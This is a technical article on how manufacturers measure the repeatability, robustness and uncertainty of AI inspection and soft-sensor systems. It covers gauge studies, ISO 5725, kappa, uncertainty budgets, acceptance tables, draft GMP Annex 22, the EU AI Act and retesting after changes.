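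How to align stations depends on how they differ. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki, 2026) separates differences in baseline from differences in slope. In its data, from five laboratories that examined lung fluid from rats, the variance between laboratories for one enzyme was 11 times the repeat variance, and nearly all of it came from differences in baseline. The distinction also applies to cameras. A station that reads every part 0.02 mm too long needs a constant correction. A station with a slightly wrong pixel scale might read a 20 mm part 0.02 mm too long and a 100 mm part 0.10 mm too long, and no constant correction would fix both.

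#### When the percentages mislead

%GRR depends on how much the parts vary. If the plant improves its machining and the spread of the parts falls from 0.095 to 0.04 mm, %GRR doubles to 60% even though the stations work as before. A tester can also lower %GRR by choosing unusually varied parts. The precision-to-tolerance ratio avoids both problems because it does not depend on the spread of the parts.

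The precision-to-tolerance ratio can improve even as measurements become less accurate. This matters particularly for learned models, because a model trained on noisy data tends to shift its estimates towards the average of the training data. If a model reports only half of each part's deviation from the nominal length, the measurement spread also halves, and a precision-to-tolerance ratio of 30% falls to 15%. But a part that is 0.5 mm too long now reads 0.25 mm too long and passes a limit of 0.3 mm. A %GRR of 30% stays the same, because the spread of the parts' readings has halved too. To detect this fault, JMP recommends measuring several parts of known size across the range and plotting the error against the size, where the fault appears as a slope.

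Three stations are also very few for estimating a variance. In the example, the 95% interval for the station standard deviation runs from about 0.011 to 0.14 mm. A plant that owns only these three stations can ignore this interval and look at the three offsets directly, but if it plans to build 20 more, it can't yet predict how well they will agree. *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725* (2026) compares five resampling schemes for such variances and three ways to derive confidence intervals from them.

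### The ISO 5725 method for AI measuring devices

Road inspectors are beginning to replace costly instruments with ordinary cameras and a learned model that finds the road markings. *Estimating the repeatability and reproducibility of an AI-embedded measuring device* (2025) argues that the model's F1 score on a dataset does not ensure that it will work at a new site and does not account for uncertainty. Inspection stations share this problem. The paper proposes a method for estimating the device's repeatability and reproducibility that draws on the ISO 5725 series, which laboratories use to judge measurement methods.

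The series treats a result as the sum of three terms:

result = general mean + laboratory's deviation + random error.

For a road camera, repeating a test would mean driving the same vehicle over the same stretch of road several times under the same conditions, and testing in another laboratory would mean using another vehicle with its own camera. In a factory, each station takes the place of a laboratory. The method treats the camera and model as one instrument, so it needs no access to the model.

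With *p* stations that each measure the same part *n* times, the calculation is short. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of quality measures for medical AI, gives it as

reproducibility variance = variance of the *p* station averages + (1 − 1/*n*) × repeat variance.

The second term is needed because the variance of an average of *n* readings includes only 1/*n* of the repeat variance. In the length example, the station averages for one part should have a variance of 0.0005 + 0.0004/3 = 0.00063. Adding two thirds of 0.0004 gives 0.0009.

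This 0.0009 is the reproducibility variance as defined in ISO 5725, but in a gauge study the reproducibility variance is 0.0005. Takeshita and colleagues point out that the ISO definition includes the repeat variance, while gauge studies count only the variance between laboratories or operators. The same stations therefore have a reproducibility standard deviation of 0.030 mm by the ISO definition and 0.022 mm by the gauge-study definition.

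The ISO figures can easily be used for a daily check. *Estimating the repeatability limit* (Bozonnet, 2022) gives the rule that two results obtained under repeatability conditions should differ by less than 2.8 repeatability standard deviations in 95% of cases. The factor is 1.96 × √2, since the difference between two readings has twice the variance of a single reading. An operator who presents a part twice to one station should therefore rarely see a difference above 2.8 × 0.02 = 0.056 mm. Between two stations, the limit is 2.8 × 0.03 = 0.084 mm.

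ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025), the third edition of the basic method, covers only measurements on a continuous scale, according to the scope listed by ASN, Senegal's standards body. The method therefore applies to lengths and defect scores but not to accept-or-reject verdicts.

### Agreement between verdicts

For verdicts, the simplest measure is the share of parts on which two stations agree. It looks good whenever defects are rare, because two stations that accept nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

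*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each station kept its rejection rate but assigned its verdicts at random. If the stations' rejection rates are *q*₁ and *q*₂, *p*ₑ is *q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.75 are good and values below 0.40 are poor.

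Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two verdicts per part. For each part, the analyst calculates the share of pairs of verdicts that agree, averages it over the parts to get *p*ₒ, and takes *p*ₑ = *q*² + (1 − *q*)², where *q* is the overall rejection rate. Suppose three stations judge ten parts. All three reject four of the parts and accept another four. Of the remaining two parts, one is rejected by two stations and the other by one. All pairs of verdicts agree for eight parts, and one pair in three agrees for the other two, so *p*ₒ is (8 + 2/3)/10 = 0.87. Half of the 30 verdicts are rejections, so *p*ₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.73. If every station also sees each part three times, the analyst should calculate one kappa for the repeats within each station and another between stations, because pooling all nine verdicts would hide whether the disagreement is within stations or between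 them.

Rare defects distort both kappas. Take two stations that each catch 96% of scratched parts and wrongly reject 1% of good ones, and assume that their mistakes are independent:

| Share of scratched parts | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 98.0% | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.08 |

The stations are equally good in all three rows, yet kappa falls from excellent to almost zero while the plain agreement rises. The low value is partly justified, because when one part in a thousand is scratched, about ten of every eleven rejects are good parts, and the second station would confirm only 9% of the first station's rejects. But kappa depends on the defect rate as well as the quality of the stations, so a plant can't compare values from lines with different defect rates. In practice, stations with the same model tend to reject the same good parts, which raises kappa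 without making the verdicts better.

A study with equal numbers of scratched and good parts avoids the collapse, but its kappa does not describe agreement in production. It is safer to report agreement separately for scratched and good parts, with the counts. Kappa is also undefined for the model that accepts everything, because *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

*A model and method for analyzing the precision of binary measurement methods* (2020) analyzes yes-or-no results with the beta-binomial distribution, in which the probability of a "yes" varies from one laboratory to another. Fang and Chen developed a method for stations that count defects on semiconductor wafers. Most wafers have none, and different kinds of defect often occur together, so the usual assumption that measurements are normally distributed does not hold.

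If a model calculates a score before giving a verdict, the tester can avoid these problems by analysing the scores. *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023) recommends calculating repeatability and reproducibility from a continuous output such as a probability.

### From sensitivity to repeatability

A perturbation test measures how far the score moves when the input changes by a known amount, while a gauge study measures how far it moves under the station's normal input variation. A tester who knows the size of that variation can use the perturbation test to predict the gauge study's result.

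Call the input *x* and the score *f*(*x*). Each presentation adds a small random disturbance *δ*, which averages zero. The gradient *g* lists how much the score changes per unit of each disturbance. For small disturbances,

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *g*ᵀ*δ*.

The first term on the right is constant, so only the second one varies. Its variance is the average of (*g*ᵀ*δ*)², which equals *g*ᵀ times the average of *δδ*ᵀ times *g*. That average is the covariance matrix *Σ* of the disturbances, which holds the variance of each disturbance and how far they vary together. Therefore

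variance of the score ≈ *g*ᵀ*Σg*.

Metrologists call this the law of propagation of uncertainty. Lanza and colleagues write it as *J* · *M* · *J*ᵀ, where *J* contains the sensitivities and *M* contains the covariances of the inputs.

In an earlier example, a scratched part's score fell by 0.005 for every 1% of light lost. Suppose it also changes by 0.4 for every millimetre the part moves sideways. Between presentations, the light reaching the scratch varies with a standard deviation of 6%, because the part sits at a slightly different angle each time, and the part's position varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. The variation in light contributes 0.005 × 6 = 0.03 to the standard deviation of the score, and the variation in position contributes 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the two vary independently, the predicted standard deviation of the score is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. If a tilted part also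 tends to sit to one side, the two effects can reinforce or partly cancel each other. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.061 if they reinforce each other and 0.036 if they partly cancel.

Covariance is also why a test with random pixel noise is a poor guide to repeatability. Independent noise in thousands of pixels mostly averages out, whereas a tilted part changes many neighbouring pixels together. Such a test can predict only the effect of camera noise.

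#### From score noise to changed verdicts

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a part whose average score is 0.10 above the threshold has a margin of two standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, the part scores below the threshold in 2.3% of presentations. Two presentations disagree when exactly one of them gives a score below the threshold, which has a probability of 2 × 0.023 × 0.977, or about 4.4%.

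| Margin | Wrong side of the threshold | Two presentations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.10 | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 0.15 | 0.13% | 0.27% |
| 0.20 | 0.003% | 0.006% |

The number of disagreements per day depends on how many parts have average scores near the threshold. If these scores are spread roughly evenly there, the expected number is 1.13 × score noise × parts per day per unit of score. With ten parts a day in every 0.01 of score, presenting each part twice would give about 1.13 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 56 disagreements a day. Halving the score noise would halve this number. An engineer can halve the noise with a better fixture, which reduces *Σ*, or by training the model to react less to position, which reduces *g*.

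Comparing the prediction with a gauge study is a good test of the perturbation plan. If the measured score noise across repeated presentations is 0.08 and the formula predicts 0.05, another source contributes √(0.08² − 0.05²) ≈ 0.06. The plan has probably left out a disturbance, such as reflections from the operator's clothing. If the measured noise is lower than predicted, the severity scale may be too harsh for changes between one presentation and the next, which is likely when the tester has calibrated it on a lamp log covering several months.

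### Where the approximation fails

The formula approximates the model with a straight line, which is inaccurate where the response is curved. At the best focus, for example, moving the part either way lowers the score, so the gradient is zero and the formula predicts no noise. If a shift of 0.1 mm lowers the score by 0.05 and a shift of 0.2 mm lowers it by 0.20, and the distance varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, the score falls by 0.05 on average and varies with a standard deviation of 0.07.

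Scores that run from 0 to 1 respond less to changes in the input near both ends of the range. A model may look very stable on a part that scores 0.99 and be very sensitive on one that scores 0.60, so an average gradient over all parts underestimates the noise near the threshold, where verdicts are most likely to flip. The tester should calculate a separate average for parts near the threshold.

A model's score can also change abruptly. Many stations first locate the part and crop the image around it, and if a shadow makes the software choose the wrong edge, the score may change completely. With such events, the scores no longer follow a normal distribution. In the table above, a part with a margin of 0.20 has three chances in 100,000 of a wrong verdict, but if a metal chip tilts one part in 500 far enough to change the verdict, the true figure is about 70 times higher. A gauge study with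 90 presentations would probably miss these events too, which is a reason to search for rare failures separately.

The formula covers only random variation around a fixed average. As a lamp ages, the average shifts, and adding more presentations on the same afternoon will not reveal the shift.

Where a linear approximation is too crude, the tester can use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random disturbances, runs the model on each and measures the spread of the outputs. It needs no gradient and works for nonlinear and discontinuous models. Lanza and colleagues note that metrology guidance recommends a million samples for a 95% interval. At 20 milliseconds per run, this takes about five and a half hours for one image, but a million runs of a soft sensor with six inputs can take only seconds or minutes.

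### Uncertainty and traceability of learned models

Repeatability and reproducibility are only part of a measurement's uncertainty. A complete uncertainty statement must also cover bias and the instrument's calibration, and follow the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM). According to Lanza and colleagues, the guide requires engineers to define the measured quantity, model its relationship to the inputs, give every input an uncertainty, document the assumptions and report the result with a level of confidence. The measurement must also be traceable, meaning that a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference such as the metre.

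The 2026 review finds that learned models only partly fit this framework. A trained network with fixed weights is a function, so engineers can propagate input uncertainties through it, and several groups have done so layer by layer or by simulation. Training data pose a harder problem. Most models treat their inputs and training data as free of error, which undermines traceability, according to Lanza and colleagues. For example, a soft sensor's thermocouples may have an unbroken chain of calibrations, while the laboratory values it was trained on have none.

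One group in the review studied a model that measures injection-moulded parts from pictures. They varied the camera settings to find the uncertainty from camera and lighting, and trained the model repeatedly to find the uncertainty from the training data, including differences between the people who had marked the pictures. Retraining is therefore a separate source of measurement uncertainty, which a gauge study with one frozen model cannot detect.

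The review concludes that figures for classifiers, such as precision and detection rate, are informative but not traceable under the GUM. VDA's guideline for such systems, volume 5.3, instead calls for false-positive and false-negative rates, ideally from real or simulated samples, and permits expert review for low-risk tasks.

#### A complete budget for weld pores

*Traceability and uncertainty of defects automated measurements by CNN-powered Machine Vision Systems* (Maculotti, Giorio and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work it takes to get traceable results from a system that measures pores on the surface of aluminium welds. In the highest quality class, a pore may be at most 0.4 mm wide, and the researchers allowed an expanded uncertainty of up to a third of that, or 133 micrometres.

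A network marks the pores in the pictures, and a camera system with a turntable converts the marked pixels into positions in millimetres. The researchers calibrated the camera system on a machined step that a coordinate measuring machine had measured, and found a standard uncertainty of 50.9 micrometres. They compared the network's pore outlines with those drawn by experts and found an uncertainty of 42.1 micrometres. The combined uncertainty is √(50.9² + 42.1²) = 66.1 micrometres, and doubling it gives an expanded uncertainty of about 132 micrometres, just within the limit.

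They also tried a second camera and a second network:

| Camera | Network | IoU | Uncertainty from the network | Expanded uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basler | LinkNet | 0.704 | 129.9 µm | 279.0 µm |
| Basler | U-Net | 0.694 | 80.5 µm | 190.4 µm |
| Olympus | LinkNet | 0.658 | 54.4 µm | 149.0 µm |
| Olympus | U-Net | 0.665 | 42.1 µm | 132.2 µm |

The combination with the best overlap (IoU) had the largest uncertainty, and only the one with the third-best IoU met the limit. An engineer who chose by IoU would have picked a system that could not verify the tolerance.

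By far the largest item in the camera system's uncertainty budget was the system's average error of 82.7 micrometres on the calibration step. The budget includes this error as uncertainty, but subtracting a known error is usually better. If the error is the same on welds as on the step, correcting it would reduce the expanded uncertainty to roughly 91 micrometres without any change to the network. The figure for the network, however, is probably too low because it treats the experts' outlines as exact.

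A plant can use the expanded uncertainty to protect its customers. Lanza and colleagues describe guard bands, which narrow the range of accepted readings by the uncertainty at each end. With a permitted deviation of ±0.3 mm and an expanded uncertainty of 0.06 mm, the station would accept only readings within ±0.24 mm. This reduces the risk of passing a bad part but rejects more good parts near the limits, so poor repeatability increases scrap.

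## Deciding acceptance, recording the evidence and testing again after changes

After testing, a plant has separate results for clean pictures, for each disturbance, for its computers and for the whole station. Each result needs its own limit, and the plant should approve the model only if all the results meet their limits. A missing or inconclusive result counts as a failure, because otherwise the plant could avoid failing a hard test by skipping it.

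### An acceptance table with one failure

In this invented example, the plant has retrained the scratch station's model and collected 200 scratched and 1,000 good housings to test it. The test must show with 95% confidence that the model catches at least 90% of scratched housings and rejects at most 2% of good ones. With these sample sizes, the model passes if it misses no more than 12 scratched housings and rejects no more than 12 good ones.

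| Test | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lamp, sharp focus | 12 missed, 12 false rejects | 7 and 8 | Pass |
| Lamp dimmed to 0.85 | 12 and 12 | 9 and 6 | Pass |
| Lamp brightened to 1.10 | 12 and 12 | 8 and 11 | Pass |
| Strongest realistic blur | 12 and 12 | 11 and 9 | Pass |
| Dim light and blur together | 12 and 12 | 12 and 7 | Pass |
| Left half of the lamp 20% dimmer | 12 and 12 | 31 and 9 | Fail |
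| Flips between the test computer and the stations' computers | 1 in 1,200 stored pictures | 0 | Pass |
| Standard deviation of a part's score across presentations and stations | 0.05 | 0.04 | Pass |

With the half-failed lamp, the model's detection rate is 84.5%, so while the fault lasted the customer would receive about 78 scratched housings per million instead of the permitted 50. Someone who looked only at the model's accuracy in this test and its average detection rate would approve it, because it still judges 1,160 of the 1,200 parts correctly (96.7%) and its detection rate averages 93.5% over the six lighting and focus tests.

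The plant has four ways to deal with the failure:

- Fix the lamp. An operator photographs a grey card at the start of each shift and replaces the lamp if its two halves differ by more than 5%. The strongest realistic unevenness is then 5%, and the tester repeats that one test at the new level.
- Narrow the domain of use. If 26 of the 31 missed parts have a brushed surface, the plant could approve the model for polished housings only. This also shrinks the test. With five misses, the plant needs 103 polished scratched parts to prove a 90% detection rate, and if half of its 200 are polished, it is three short.
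- Retrain the model on pictures taken under half-failed lamps. The result is a new model, so the tester has to repeat every row, preferably with new parts, because the engineers now know which ones the old model missed.
- Send doubtful parts to a person. If 24 of the 31 missed parts scored between 0.35 and 0.50, and an inspector who rechecks that range finds 22 of them, only nine escape. If 2% of good parts also score in that range, a line that makes 10,000 good parts a day needs 200 extra checks.

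Fixing the lamp is usually the best first choice because it leaves the model and its other results unchanged. The plant chose the range for rechecking after seeing where these 31 parts scored, so the range needs to be confirmed on new parts.

### The Industrial AI Robustness Card

Anyone who later questions the acceptance decision will need the evidence behind it. The Industrial AI Robustness Card, which Windmann and colleagues published in 2025, is a template for recording that evidence for models that process industrial time series. Their example is a soft sensor for penicillin production. It uses an LSTM that takes 90 time steps of data from a simulated industrial fermenter and predicts the penicillin concentration over the next 30.

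| Field | What to record | Penicillin example |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Name, version and date of the model and dataset, provider, place of use | LSTM, simulated dataset IndPenSim, model ID, 4 December 2025 |
| Intended use | What the model is for, and what it is not for | Research and benchmarking, not production or automatic control |
| Data | Origin, preprocessing, quality, domain of use, stress scenarios | Simulated fermentations, with plots comparing the training data with each scenario |
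| Evaluation | Several performance measures, uncertainty, robustness in each scenario | Sensor noise, missing channels and injected faults |
| Limitations | Known gaps in the model and data | No long-term fouling, rare mechanical faults or disturbances in the feed |

The card also records whether the model's uncertainty estimates stay correct under perturbation, which perturbation tests often leave out. Many soft sensors return a range with each estimate. If a sensor gives 90% ranges, about 90 of every 100 laboratory values should fall inside them. Suppose 91 do on clean data but only 62 when a probe drifts. Operators then get less accurate estimates with ranges that understate the uncertainty, and the average error alone would not reveal the second problem. Windmann and colleagues therefore require uncertainty measures for every stress scenario as well as for the ordinary test data.

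So that others can rerun the evaluation, the card's protocol requires engineers to:

- fix the random seeds for splitting the data, initialising the model and training it
- record the version of the code and of every software library
- give each dataset an identifier that links the raw data to its preprocessing and its division into training, validation and test data
- store these identifiers next to the results and plots.

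The data should be divided by time or by whole production batches, with a gap between neighbouring periods. Readings taken a few minutes apart are nearly identical, so without a gap the first test data would closely resemble the last training data.

A factory should add to the list the seeds of the perturbation functions, the decision threshold, and the processor, number format and batch size. Windmann and colleagues say the card should "ideally" include pass marks, but a plant should treat them as compulsory, because without them the card's measurements give no basis for a decision.

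Most of the work in the penicillin case was organising the data and scenarios. Software could then generate the card, including a machine-readable copy, so making a new card for a retrained model takes little extra work.

The card covers only the model, not the complete system, so it leaves out the hardware and the user's instructions. It addresses explainability, security and interaction with operators only indirectly or not at all. Windmann and colleagues state that the card alone is not enough for a high-risk system under EU law. The penicillin example uses simulated data, and nobody has used that soft sensor to control a real fermenter.

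### Annex 22 for medicine factories

Medicine manufacturers in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP). The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national inspectorates, have drafted an addition to the GMP rules that covers AI. The PIC/S draft, *Annex 22*, would apply to models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

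Much of the draft resembles the acceptance table above. A process expert must approve the metrics and pass marks before testing starts, and the pass marks may differ between subgroups such as defect types or sites. Each subgroup needs enough test data for adequate statistical confidence. The model must also do at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 94% of scratches, a pass mark of 90% is too low, so the plant has to measure how well its inspectors perform first.

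The draft discourages generated test data and requires a full justification for any use of it. It gives generative AI as an example but doesn't specify whether a darkened copy of a real photograph counts as generated. It also requires the test data to cover "all common and rare variations", and a plant may have no real examples of the rare ones. A cautious manufacturer would base the approval on photographs taken under altered conditions and justify any software perturbations by comparing the perturbed images with new photographs of the same parts.

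#### The determinism rule

For critical uses, the draft permits only models that are frozen and deterministic. It excludes models that keep learning in use, models that may give different outputs for identical inputs, and all generative AI and large language models. A model that returns a probability is acceptable as long as it always returns the same probability for the same input.

GMP Insiders' *Annex 22 Draft*, a guide on an industry website, justifies the rule by the need for reproducibility and control in medicine manufacturing. Determinism is also useful in investigations. If a hospital finds a cracked vial, the manufacturer can run the stored picture through the model again and get the station's original score, which helps establish whether the model or something else was at fault.

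One objection is that a deterministic model can still give wrong verdicts, or different verdicts on two photographs of the same vial. The draft also sets no tolerance, so read literally, it would exclude an ordinary image model whose score changes in the sixth decimal place with the batch size, even if its verdicts never change.

The draft's exclusion of language models is harder to justify by determinism alone. Thinking Machines made one return identical answers to 1,000 identical requests, but the draft would still exclude that model. If the real concern is that language models output made-up facts, determinism doesn't help, because a deterministic model would repeat the same made-up facts. The exclusion may still be sensible, but it needs a different justification.

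The rule is easy to follow for most inspection models and soft sensors, since engineers can fix the seed and process one input at a time. It is a much greater burden for manufacturers who want to use language models or continuously learning models.

The consultation on the draft suggested support for allowing such models, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reopened the question at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The event page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), lists the questions for the experts, including how the annex could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models and how reliably guardrails (technical safeguards around a model) can catch invented data. EMA also asked what evidence, such as stress tests and failure analyses, would justify relying on guardrails, and whether some critical decisions should stay closed to these models whatever the safeguards.

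The workshop did not change the draft, according to the software vendor Scilife. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant's column published in Pharmaceutical Online on 4 November 2026, reports that the consultation drew about 1,300 comments. EMA said in February that it expected a final document by the end of the year, but the annex was still a draft in early November.

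### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to all industries, but its accuracy and robustness requirements cover only systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

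These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. For AI in machinery, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, also by 2 August 2028.

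A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Manufacturers therefore do not yet have a harmonised standard for demonstrating robustness.

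#### Is Article 15 too vague?

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) criticise Article 15 for setting general objectives without parameters, metrics or acceptable thresholds. They argue that a claim of robustness means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must remain stable and which perturbations the system must withstand.

They illustrate this with two medical image classifiers. Researchers tested one, for kidney cancer, with six kinds of adversarial attack. Another group trained the other, for signs of tuberculosis, on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both groups measured the change in AUROC, but one measured the effect of attacks and the other the effect of a new data source, so neither test can replace the other.

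Some vagueness in the Act is unavoidable, because a law that covers both exam scoring and robot cells can hardly set a limit for lens blur. The criticism applies more strongly to the standards, which are supposed to supply the missing detail. Tamponi and colleagues doubted that general standards could do so and proposed adding specific ones for each field, along with a shared collection of tests that providers could extend. The later draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes test procedures in some detail but leaves the thresholds to its users. Until better guidance exists, a manufacturer can best defend its choices by freezing the test plan and recording the reasons for it.

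#### Are such soft sensors high-risk?

Windmann and colleagues write that soft sensors that inform manufacturing decisions, batch release or dosing will "very likely" be high-risk under Article 6 and Annex III of the EU AI Act. The text of the Act does not support this for ordinary medicine production.

Annex III lists uses in eight areas. *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High Risk AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, names them as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Estimating the penicillin in a fermenter falls under none of these areas.

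Under Article 6(1), the other route to high-risk status, the AI system must be a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product must require a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lists machinery, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices among the products covered. Penicillin is a medicine, not a medical device, and medicines are not on the list. The soft sensor does not become a component of a product covered by Annex I just because a wrong estimate could harm patients.

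Whether a soft sensor is high-risk can depend on its task. A steam-sterilised fermenter may count as pressure equipment, and the European Commission gives an AI system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown as an example of a safety component. A model that did this on the fermenter could be high-risk if the vessel required third-party assessment, even if the model used the same sensors as the penicillin model.

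The 2026 amendments clarify that AI systems used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The scratch station is therefore probably outside the high-risk category if scratches only affect appearance. A camera that detects people in a robot cell and stops the robot is a safety component.

A station that checks brake parts is harder to classify. It serves a safety purpose, but it never becomes part of the car. The draft guidelines describe a safety component as part of the regulated product, which suggests that such a station is not one. However, the Commission may revise the guidelines, which predate the amendments.

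The penicillin soft sensor would still face strict requirements under Annex 22 if it affected product quality. A manufacturer should therefore check the rules for its own industry even when the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply.

### When to test again

An approval applies to the model, station and conditions that the plant tested. Under the draft Annex 22, any change to the model, the system, the process or the objects that the model examines requires a documented assessment of whether to test again. A decision against retesting needs a full justification. The plant can save time by deciding in advance which tests each kind of change requires, for example:

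| Event | Tests to repeat at least |
|---|---|
| New lamp, lens or camera | Station study, lighting and focus tests |
| New part number, surface finish or material | Clean test and all perturbations, on samples of the new variety |
| Retrained model | Everything, plus a count of changed verdicts |
| New threshold | Every error and flip count, recalculated from the saved scores |
| New computer, driver or software library | Reference-set test |
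| New line or site | Clean test on local data, station study |
| Recalibrated laboratory analyser | Comparison of the soft sensor with new laboratory values |
| Escape reported by a customer | Tests on that type of defect, then a search for similar failures |

A change of site is easy to overlook because the software stays the same. The consultant's column in Pharmaceutical Online describes a drug company whose AI tool classified the risk of production incidents. The company trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing site and also used it at a packaging site, where it rated every incident medium or low. Quality staff approved each rating because it looked reasonable on its own. They noticed the error only when they compared several months of ratings by site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

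Under the 2026 amendments, a type of high-risk system already on the market before the new duties apply does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly, in which case the provider must comply fully. A provider that retrains the model in such a system should therefore record why it considers the change significant or not.

#### How drift monitoring triggers a retest

Some changes are unplanned. The draft Annex 22 therefore requires regular monitoring of the model's performance and its inputs, and gives deteriorating lighting as an example of such a change.

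The simplest trigger is a limit on a physical measurement. At the rate the scratch station's lamp fades, an alarm set at a brightness of 0.87 gives the plant about five weeks to replace the lamp before its brightness leaves the approved range.

For a soft sensor, software can compare each week's readings with the data from the approval test, for instance by their Wasserstein distance. The alarm threshold should be based on how much ordinary weeks differ from one another. With 20 sensors and a 1% chance of a false alarm per sensor per week, the plant would get about ten false alarms a year. Requiring two alarms in a row from the same sensor would reduce this to about one every ten years if the weeks were independent. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent than that, because one unusual week often follows another.

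Monitoring inputs can't reveal every problem. If a new strain of mould produces more penicillin at the same temperature and oxygen level, the readings look normal but the soft sensor's estimates are too low. Only fresh laboratory samples will show the error, so a plant should keep taking some even when the soft sensor seems to make them unnecessary.

Inspection stations present a similar difficulty, because defective parts that pass inspection are too rare to find by checking accepted parts at random. A better method is to run the same 20 scratched housings through the station every week and compare their scores with those from the approval test. If a part's score varies by 0.05 between presentations, the average over 20 parts varies by about 0.011. A drop of 0.04 in that average would therefore stand out, possibly before any of the 20 verdicts had changed.

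When an alarm is real, the plant first has to decide whether production can continue, perhaps with people inspecting the parts. If engineers can restore the tested conditions, for example with a new lamp, a short check with the 20 housings may be enough. If the change is permanent, such as a new alloy, the domain of use has changed, and the tester has to revise the plan and repeat the affected tests. The plant also has to recheck the parts it has made since the last good result. On a line that makes 10,000 parts a day, a weekly check can leave up to 70,000 of them in doubt, so the plant should base the interval on how many parts it would be able to recheck.
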